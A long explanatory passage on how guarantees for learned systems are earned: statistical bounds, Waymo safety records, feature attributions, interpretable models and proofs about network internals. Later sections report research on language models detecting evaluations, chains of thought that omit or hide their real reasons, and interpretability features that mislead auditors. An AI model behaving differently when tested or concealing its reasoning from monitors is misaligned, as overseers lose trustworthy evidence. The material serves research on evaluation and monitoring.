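The guarantee holds only with a stated probability because engineers have to estimate *p* from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, then by the zero-failure bound *p* is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and *R* is 0.86. If 100,000 copies agree, *R* is 1.00, so ten times as much computing extends the radius by only about a sixth.

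Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it works on networks too large for exhaustive proof methods. But the noise lowers accuracy, and the classifier must be run thousands of times for each photograph. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified to a distance of 0.5 on 49% of the test images.

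### When the tests stop resembling use

The zero-failure bound and conformal prediction both assume that new inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose the share of rainy nights rises from 10% to 40% in winter. With the coverage rates above, the sets would then contain the right label 75% of the time instead of 90%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Updating a system also breaks the assumption behind a statistical guarantee, because the test results come from the earlier version. Many of those results may still apply after a small edit to a written program, but few do after retraining, which can change every parameter.

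Attackers weaken a statistical guarantee even more, because they don't choose inputs at random. A network that has passed 10,000 random tests may still be wrong on thousands of lists, and somebody who can query it repeatedly needs to find only one. Spammers likewise keep rewording a message until it passes the filter, so the filter's score on last month's mail soon becomes a poor guide to how well it will do on new mail. The guarantee from randomised smoothing does hold against an attacker, but only for changes to the input within the distance *R*.

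If engineers learn from monitoring how the mix of inputs has changed, they can restore part of the statistical guarantee by reweighting the calibration cases. In the winter example, they would count each rainy-night case four times as heavily as before and each of the others two-thirds as heavily. This brings average coverage back to about 90%, provided the model performs as well as before within each condition.

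If they don't know what has changed but soon learn the right answers, they can adjust the threshold as they go. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a rule for this in 2021:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here αₜ is the miss rate used to set the threshold for case *t*, eₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger. With γ = 0.01 and a target of 10%, the observed miss rate over 10,000 cases must be within about one percentage point of the target, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

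This result is strong, but it applies only to a long-run average. The system could miss on most rainy nights and still meet the average by doing better in dry weather. The method also doesn't work where the right answers never become available. A monitor can then detect that the photographs look different, but not that the model has started getting them wrong.

### Language models that recognise a test

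Volkswagen's diesel cars ran human-written software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. US regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more misleading evidence.

Language models can also detect signs that a prompt is a test, even if nobody programmed them to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, the best model distinguished test transcripts from real ones well above chance, though less well than people did. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which uses transcripts from the safety evaluations that developers now run, reports that current leading models can often recognize a test.

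They also found that the measurement is sensitive to how it is set up. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results and could change which model ranked as most aware. On the same question, one model could perform well while another did little better than guessing. A low score may therefore reflect how the researchers asked the question rather than a lack of awareness.

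Researchers can study whether a model distinguishes tests from real use by examining its internal values instead of asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the internal values of each of six models. At its best layer, each probe separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe rates the test prompt as more likely to be a test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes may partly be detecting differences in topic or style, and a model that represents the distinction internally may not act on it.

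According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so frequently mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, a test run with no failures bounds its failure rate only on prompts that look like tests. Running more of these tests tightens the bound but does not extend it to other prompts. Evaluators can build tests from real conversations, which are harder to recognise as tests, or count failures after release.

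### Waymo's record on public roads

One of the fullest records of a partly learned system in use comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. The record covers the whole service, including its written software and maps, so it can't show how reliable any one neural network is.

The latest peer-reviewed results are in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study by Waymo researchers of 56.7 million miles with no human driver. They compared Waymo's cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas, using police crash records and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Waymo's crash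 rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 crash types.

Waymo has since published figures covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, using the same methods, but no journal reviewed them. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts and don't include any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

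| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals allow only for chance, and the choice of benchmark may matter more. People don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large. The benchmark also gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy streets have more crashes. It doesn't allow for time of day, and it excludes freeways. None of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts similarly caution that the cars stick to urban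 roads Waymo has already mapped.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reached a similar but less dramatic result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the work. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, judging each from its description, and found 64 over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Because there were only 64 crashes, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76% due to chance alone.

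IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures may both be right because they cover different kinds of crashes and different years, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which crashes it counts.

Another objection is that the average human driver is an easy standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Insurance claims data address the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Nobody has a comparable figure for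 sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

The evidence on deaths is still thin. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required, and that requirement assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, whoever was at fault. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis, because it includes highways and country roads. Waymo also kept changing its software, so the miles don't all belong to one system.

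Other companies' records are harder to judge because US rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. Like Waymo's studies, it finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the total than they do among human drivers. A company's vehicles could match that pattern and still crash more often than human drivers do.

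## Explaining an individual decision

A lender's low error rate is no comfort to an applicant it has wrongly turned down, who wants to know why and perhaps what to do about it. If a short written program made the decision, the answer is easy to find. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a high income ($40,000 or more) and no past default (failure to repay an earlier loan).

```python
def decide(income, past_default):
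    if income < 40000:    # requirement 1: can afford the repayments
        return "refuse"
    if past_default:      # requirement 2: has repaid earlier loans
        return "refuse"
    return "approve"
```

An execution trace records the steps a program took on one input. For an applicant with an income of $52,000 and a past default, it shows that the first condition was false, the second was true, and the program returned "refuse". The comment beside the second condition identifies the requirement it implements. With this information, an applicant who has never defaulted can ask the lender to correct the record, and one who defaulted 20 years ago can argue that the requirement is too strict.

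The trace is faithful because it describes exactly what produced the output, but it can leave out something the applicant needs to know. For someone with an income of $30,000 and a past default, the program stops at the first condition and never checks the second. If that applicant came back with a better-paid job, the program would refuse them again because of the default.

### Large and secret programs

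The trace of a large program may run to millions of steps, and somebody has to work out which of them mattered. The person affected by the decision can rarely do this, even if the program's owner lets them see the code.

The owner of a system often doesn't disclose how it reaches its decisions. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts used widely in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone would be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of training it. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if the company published the formula, but the formula is a trade secret. A judge therefore can't see from the score that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

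Defendants can't check the arithmetic either. People enter more than 130 factors into COMPAS from a survey. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one mistake. A defendant who finds a mistake can't tell whether it changed the score.

### Sharing out the credit among the inputs

The trace of a neural network is a long list of multiplications, so developers usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. One common kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output.

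Many attribution tools use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The method starts from a baseline input, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and measures how much each switch changes the output. These changes can depend on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders.

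Let x₁ be 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 for a clean record and 0 for a past default. The credit rule computes x₁x₂, where 1 means approval. The calculation below compares this rule with a model that averages the same two features, using an applicant with both advantages, (1, 1), and a baseline with neither, (0, 0).

| | Credit rule, x₁x₂ | Average, (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
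| Change when income switches first | 0 | ½ |
| Change when income switches second | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value of income | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of the clean record | ½ | ½ |
| Output if the applicant loses the high income | 0 | ½ |

The two models have the same Shapley values, but losing the high income lowers the output to 0 in one and only to ½ in the other. In a third model, which approves anyone with either advantage, each feature also has a Shapley value of ½, but losing the high income wouldn't change the output.

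Attributions for a refusal can be even less helpful. With the same baseline, an applicant with a high income and a past default gets a Shapley value of zero for both features, because the credit rule returns 0 at every step. Yet a clean record would have changed the decision. If the baseline is (1, 1) instead, the record gets −1 and income gets 0, so the applicant can see that the record led to the refusal. The popular software package SHAP usually averages over many baselines from the training data. It also has to estimate the Shapley values, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each extra feature and exceeds 10³⁹ for a model with 130 features.

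### What attributions cannot guarantee

These examples use features that are either 0 or 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar problem affects continuous features for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

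Such methods can go wrong even for a model with one feature. Suppose a model scores applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the score at zero. If those scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the attribution is 0.5 whether the score is rising or falling at the applicant's income, so the applicant can't use it to find out whether a higher income would help.

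The general result requires two assumptions. First, the feature can take any value in an interval around the input, and the baseline includes values in that interval but outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of models can combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both.

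Therefore, no test that uses only the attribution can do better than guessing in the worst case. If a test detects a behaviour at least 80% of the time in every model that has it, the test also raises a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some model without it.

Training might rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attributions could predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

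Attribution can also fail on very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. An explanation of the credit rule could then attribute the approval to the high income and clean record together, which describes the rule better than attributing half to each.

A more direct remedy is to change the input and run the model again. The credit rule has two 0/1 features, so four runs cover every possible input. For continuous features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random trials are needed to detect whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five trials detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%. When ten features change together,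 detecting it takes roughly 20,000 trials.

Shapley values still correctly divide the gap between two outputs according to a stated rule, but it is a mistake to use them to predict what would happen if one feature changed.

### Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes one minimal change to the input that would reverse the decision. Rudin gives the example of a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once on the altered application, and the lender reveals little else about how the model works.

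Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision isn't the same for everyone. One applicant may find it easier to pay off $1,000 of debt, another to earn $3,000 more, and the lender can't tell which from its data. Some changes are impossible, such as undoing a past default. The explanation also holds only if nothing else changes. If the applicant pays off the debt but changes jobs in the meantime, or the lender retrains the model, the result may be different.

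A sufficient reason shows which facts settled the decision. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) formally defines it as an "abductive explanation", a set of feature values that guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take, and from which nothing can be removed without losing that guarantee. The paper explains that a tool can find one by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn, keeping a feature if the decision could change without it.

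One model approves only applicants with both a high income and a clean record. In that model, the default alone is a sufficient reason to refuse the applicant with a high income and a past default. There are two sufficient reasons to refuse the applicant with a low income and a past default, since either fact is enough. In the other model, either a high income or a clean record is sufficient for approval. Sufficient reasons therefore distinguish two models that have the same Shapley values.

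Sufficient reasons can also explain the output of the program that finds the largest of four numbers. For the list 7, 52, 19, 30, the sufficient reason for the answer 52 is the whole list, because any number left unspecified could be larger than 52. For 7, 63, 19, 30, the 63 alone is enough, because no allowed number is larger.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation for neural networks. To drop a feature, the tool has to prove that no combination of values for the free features would change the decision. In the worst case, the time needed for this kind of proof grows exponentially with the size of a ReLU network. A tiny colour photograph could require 3,072 such proofs, one for each colour value.

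Some methods reduce computation by giving up some precision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a method that looks for the reason in a much smaller network, built so that any features sufficient for the decision there are also sufficient in the original. The reason may include features that the original doesn't need, so the method gradually enlarges the smaller network to remove them. *FAME* (2026) applies abstract interpretation and reports the first explanations of its type for a ResNet, a common design of image classifier, on small colour photographs. But a proof that several hundred pixels guarantee the label "truck" may not help a person understand why the network chose that label.

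### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, instead of explaining complicated models afterwards. Her main example is a model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

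Although the model looks hand-written, an algorithm called CORELS learned it from data by choosing the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so corrects at least 1% of the training cases. A defendant can trace the result just as a loan applicant can trace the credit rule. However, the algorithm chose the age limit of 23 because it fitted the data from one county, not because a requirement called for it.

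Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong about the rest, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while giving the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Black defendants could still have received worse scores, but ProPublica's model could not show how COMPAS calculated them.

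Her example from image recognition is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a label. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the photograph affected each label, but not how the network used them.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to simple models that imitate a black box on all inputs. A sufficient reason concerns a single decision and comes with a proof, so it can be exactly right without replacing the model. But such proofs are hardest to get for the large networks that most need explaining, so Rudin's advice is still sound wherever a simple model is accurate enough. She suggests that regulators could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make companies report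 how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

How often simple models are accurate enough is partly an empirical question. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for tables of data with meaningful columns such as income or age. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it.

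Later studies mostly suggest that interpretable models lose little accuracy on tables of data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises one study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which interpretable models were slightly less accurate than opaque ones, and another of public policy problems, which found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites further evidence against a trade-off. Its own experiments compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets, so they don't show how the methods' accuracy compares with that of black boxes. No method was consistently best in classification, so a developer who finds one interpretable method inaccurate should try others.

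The cost is higher when the effect of one feature depends on others. Generalised additive models, a popular interpretable type, calculate

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

and people can inspect each function as a curve on a graph. Suppose that either of two drugs helps a patient, but taking both does no more good than taking neither. In an additive model, the scores for the two single drugs must add up to the same total as the scores for both and neither. It therefore can't put both single drugs above the threshold for "helps" and the other two cases below it.

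*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse where complex interactions dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that additive models built from neural networks often lag behind transformers and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Newer designs may narrow the gap. In tests by its developers, *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched the black-box models on two datasets and was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on a third.

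Developers can also add functions of pairs of features, which people can inspect as contour plots. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these plots are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. He restricted each function to a simple hump and found that accuracy on six datasets was comparable to that of standard additive models and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs. A model from an "interpretable" class can therefore be unreadable, sometimes without being much more accurate than a readable one.

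Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into the networks. One approach is to classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with stored examples, called prototypes, and show the user the ones that matched. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) points out that the prototypes shown are usually not enough to determine the decision. The explanation can therefore mislead users even though developers designed the network to be interpretable.

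Language is harder still, because the meaning of a word depends heavily on the words around it. An additive model that gives each word its own score would probably count both words in "not bad" as negative. Nobody has a short list of rules or a set of curves that can do what current language models do. Rudin's argument still applies when an organisation uses a language model for a decision that a simple model could make from a table of data, such as whether to approve a loan.

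### Whether stated reasoning reflects the real reasons

Language models can produce explanations of their own answers. Many now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an execution trace, but the model generates it the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the answer.

Asking a model contradictory questions can expose a mismatch between its explanation and how it reached its answer. For example, it can be asked whether one river is longer than another, and then whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a different argument each time, can't have reached both answers by a consistent comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such cases in ordinary questions. Models trained to reason at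 length before answering did better but weren't entirely faithful.

Another approach is to give the model a reason to change its answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

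These figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The figures depend more on whether researchers examine the chain of thought or the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers, which may be all that a user sees.

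Planted hints are artificial, and newer models may simply ignore them, which leaves nothing to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated

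gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. It varied by subject, averaging 43% on diabetes and 6% on moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall comes from models that answer the same question differently at different times, so even a perfect explanation couldn't make them fully predictable.

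Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which the researchers interpret as evidence that models have some access to their own decision process. But the substitutes produced about nine-tenths as much gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from any sensible account of why someone might give that answer. As with ProPublica's model of COMPAS, an explanation can help people predict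 a system's output without describing how the system produced it.

Training can improve these explanations. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example where a model, after training, first writes an argument for "yes" and then writes that it will answer "no" to defer to the user's opinion. It is hard to tell how much explanations improve because, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out, researchers have no definitive measure of faithfulness when they don't know the model's real reasoning. They can look for that reasoning in the network's internal activity, but that is a separate and substantial task.

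Each existing test also detects only some failures. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish three kinds. The model may make up a justification after it has settled on an answer, which planted hints can reveal. The text may help the model compute without describing the computation, so researchers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. The choice of words may also hide a message, so researchers reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance drops, this suggests that the exact words carried hidden information. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports results for all three.

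Newer models won't necessarily be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

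## Turning knowledge of a network's internals into proofs

Neural network verifiers treat a network as a large formula and don't use knowledge of what it has learned to do. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's parameters and internal activity to find the procedure it carries out, could supply that knowledge. Gross and colleagues tried this on their transformers that find the largest of four numbers. They wanted to prove how accurate each network is over all 16,777,216 possible lists, using far less computation than running it on every list.

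### How the attention head finds the largest number

The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number with the most weight. It gives each number a score, which rises by about 1.236 when the number increases by 1, and makes the weight proportional to *e* raised to the score. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 (*e*^1.236) times as much weight as the number one below it. In the list 7, 52, 19, 30, the 52 gets hundreds of billions of times as much weight as the 30.

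The network copies a number by adding an amount, set by its trained parameters, to the score of each of the 64 possible answers. Except for numbers below about seven, each number adds the most to the score of its matching answer, on average about 22 points more than to the others.

Lists such as 51, 51, 51, 52 are harder. The 52 gets 53% of the weight and the three 51s share the other 47%, so with average values the answer 52 would lead 51 by only about 1.5 points. The network also has a direct path that carries the last number in the list around the attention head to the answer scores. This path typically adds or subtracts about 2.5 points, which could reverse the lead. A proof has to allow for it, even though it doesn't change the answer on most lists.

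The order of the numbers hardly affects accuracy. When the researchers switched off the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Three proofs about the same networks

Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways to prove a lower bound on accuracy. The table compares three of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks. The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, even if the proof's account of its structure is right.

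| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list. It needs no understanding of the network's internals, so it has to look up 64 answer scores for each list.

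The cubic proof relies mainly on the network's design. Take a list whose largest number is *m* and whose last number is *q*, and compare the score for *m* with the score for some wrong answer. Leaving aside the small effect of position,

lead of *m* × total weight = sum over the four numbers *t* of *w*(*t*) × (*c*(*t*) + *d*(*q*)).

Here *w*(*t*) is the weight of *t* before the head scales the weights to add up to 1, *c*(*t*) is what copying *t* adds to the lead, and *d*(*q*) is what the direct path adds. Each number contributes its own term, whatever the other numbers are. The total for 7, 52, 19, 30 is therefore halfway between the totals for 7, 52, 7, 30 and 19, 52, 19, 30. If the network is right on both of those lists, their totals are positive, so the total for the original list is also positive and the network is right on it too.

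A computer then needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are about 87,000 of these, each in a few versions. The proof is called "cubic" because this count grows with the cube of the number of possible values. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because the proof assumes the worst order and does not count a list as correct if the network might fail on one of the simpler lists.

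The sub-cubic proof avoids going through combinations of three numbers by using what the researchers learned about the trained parameters. Attention hardly depends on the last number and rises steadily with size, so numbers far below the largest get almost no weight. The proof assumes that they all do as much harm as the worst of them, instead of checking them one by one. It treats the direct path in a similar way. This takes about a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but the bound falls to 70.2%.

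Even this proof requires looking up about as many numbers as the network has parameters. One reason is that Gross and colleagues know that the head copies numbers, but not how it copies 64 different numbers using rows of only 32 values. The proof therefore has to calculate the whole 64-by-64 table of what each number adds to each answer.

Once somebody has found the written program's loop invariant, a few sentences are enough to prove that the program is correct on every list, however long. For the transformers, people can prove once that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, but a computer then has to run that calculation on each network's parameters, and run it again if an engineer retrains the network.

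The method extends to longer lists. For transformers that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### The price of what nobody understands

Researchers often test an explanation by switching off the parts of the network that are unimportant according to that explanation. If the network still works, they have evidence that the explanation is right. When they prove something about the original network, they can't switch anything off, so they have to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most harm.

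As in range analysis, taking the worst case of each part separately can make the bound much lower than it needs to be, because the worst cases of two parts may never occur together. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

Errors also compound when several approximations are combined. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a very simple pattern describes the product almost perfectly. When the researchers instead simplified each matrix before multiplying and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the possible error in the product became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting bound was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly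 cancel, which would make this a serious problem for larger networks.

### Using a proof to test an explanation

A proof that relies on an explanation has to assume the worst about anything important the explanation leaves out, which lowers the bound. Gross and colleagues looked for this effect in proofs that replace the attention scores with a single simple pattern. Across the 151 networks, the bounds tended to be higher where the pattern fitted better. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

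Such a test would be useful because researchers can disagree about how a network works. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that studied the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that had both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend proofs of this kind because the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity. Both measures are necessary, since brute force gives a perfect bound without explaining anything. (Jaburi had helped Gross and colleagues with one of their proofs.) *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wilson Wu and others later applied the test to this kind of task, which involves combining symmetry operations. A more detailed explanation gave a better bound from a proof of the same length.

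A high bound is good evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found the right mathematics. In one set of proofs, Gross and colleagues replaced the direct path with a simple pattern and a small remainder. One way of bounding the remainder guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, or about 57 correct lists out of nearly 17 million. A cleverer way guaranteed 63.3% for the same networks, using the same explanation.

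### Circuits that provably match the network

Researchers who can't explain a whole network may look for a circuit, a part of it that seems responsible for a particular behaviour. They usually fix the rest of the network at constant values and check on sample inputs that the circuit still gives nearly the same output as the full network. The outputs might differ on a slightly different input.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose algorithms that find circuits with proofs attached. They prove two kinds of agreement:

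- For every image within a small distance of a set of chosen images, the circuit's output stays within a stated tolerance of the full network's output, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values.
- For the chosen images themselves, the outputs stay within the tolerance even if the rest of the network takes any values that it could produce on some image in a stated region.

For the first kind of proof, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then proves a limit on how much the two outputs can differ. They tested the method on vision networks that are common in verification research, not on language models. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods stopped matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to the input.

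The algorithms also give guarantees about size. The simplest ones remove one component at a time as long as the proof still succeeds, and a thorough version stops when no single component can be removed. The result may still be larger than necessary. If three components contribute *x*, *y* and −*y* to a sum, removing either of the last two alone changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues define stricter kinds of minimality that exclude such cases, some of which take much more computation to achieve.

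These guarantees are local, unlike the accuracy bounds for the largest-of-four transformers, which cover every possible input. They also establish only that the circuit behaves like the network, not that the network is correct or that people can understand the circuit.

### Attempts on language models

In a language model, a single unit often responds to many unrelated topics, so researchers usually train a second network to stand in for part of the model. This second network represents the model's activity as a short list of active features, each with a readable label. An explanation based on these features is reliable only to the extent that the second network matches the model.

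Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested stand-ins for five small language models by rewording sentences. In their leading example, the features first indicate that a request is about cultivating a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they indicate that it is about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through. With one stand-in for the 2019 model GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym could displace more than half of the 20 most active features in the worst-affected layer.

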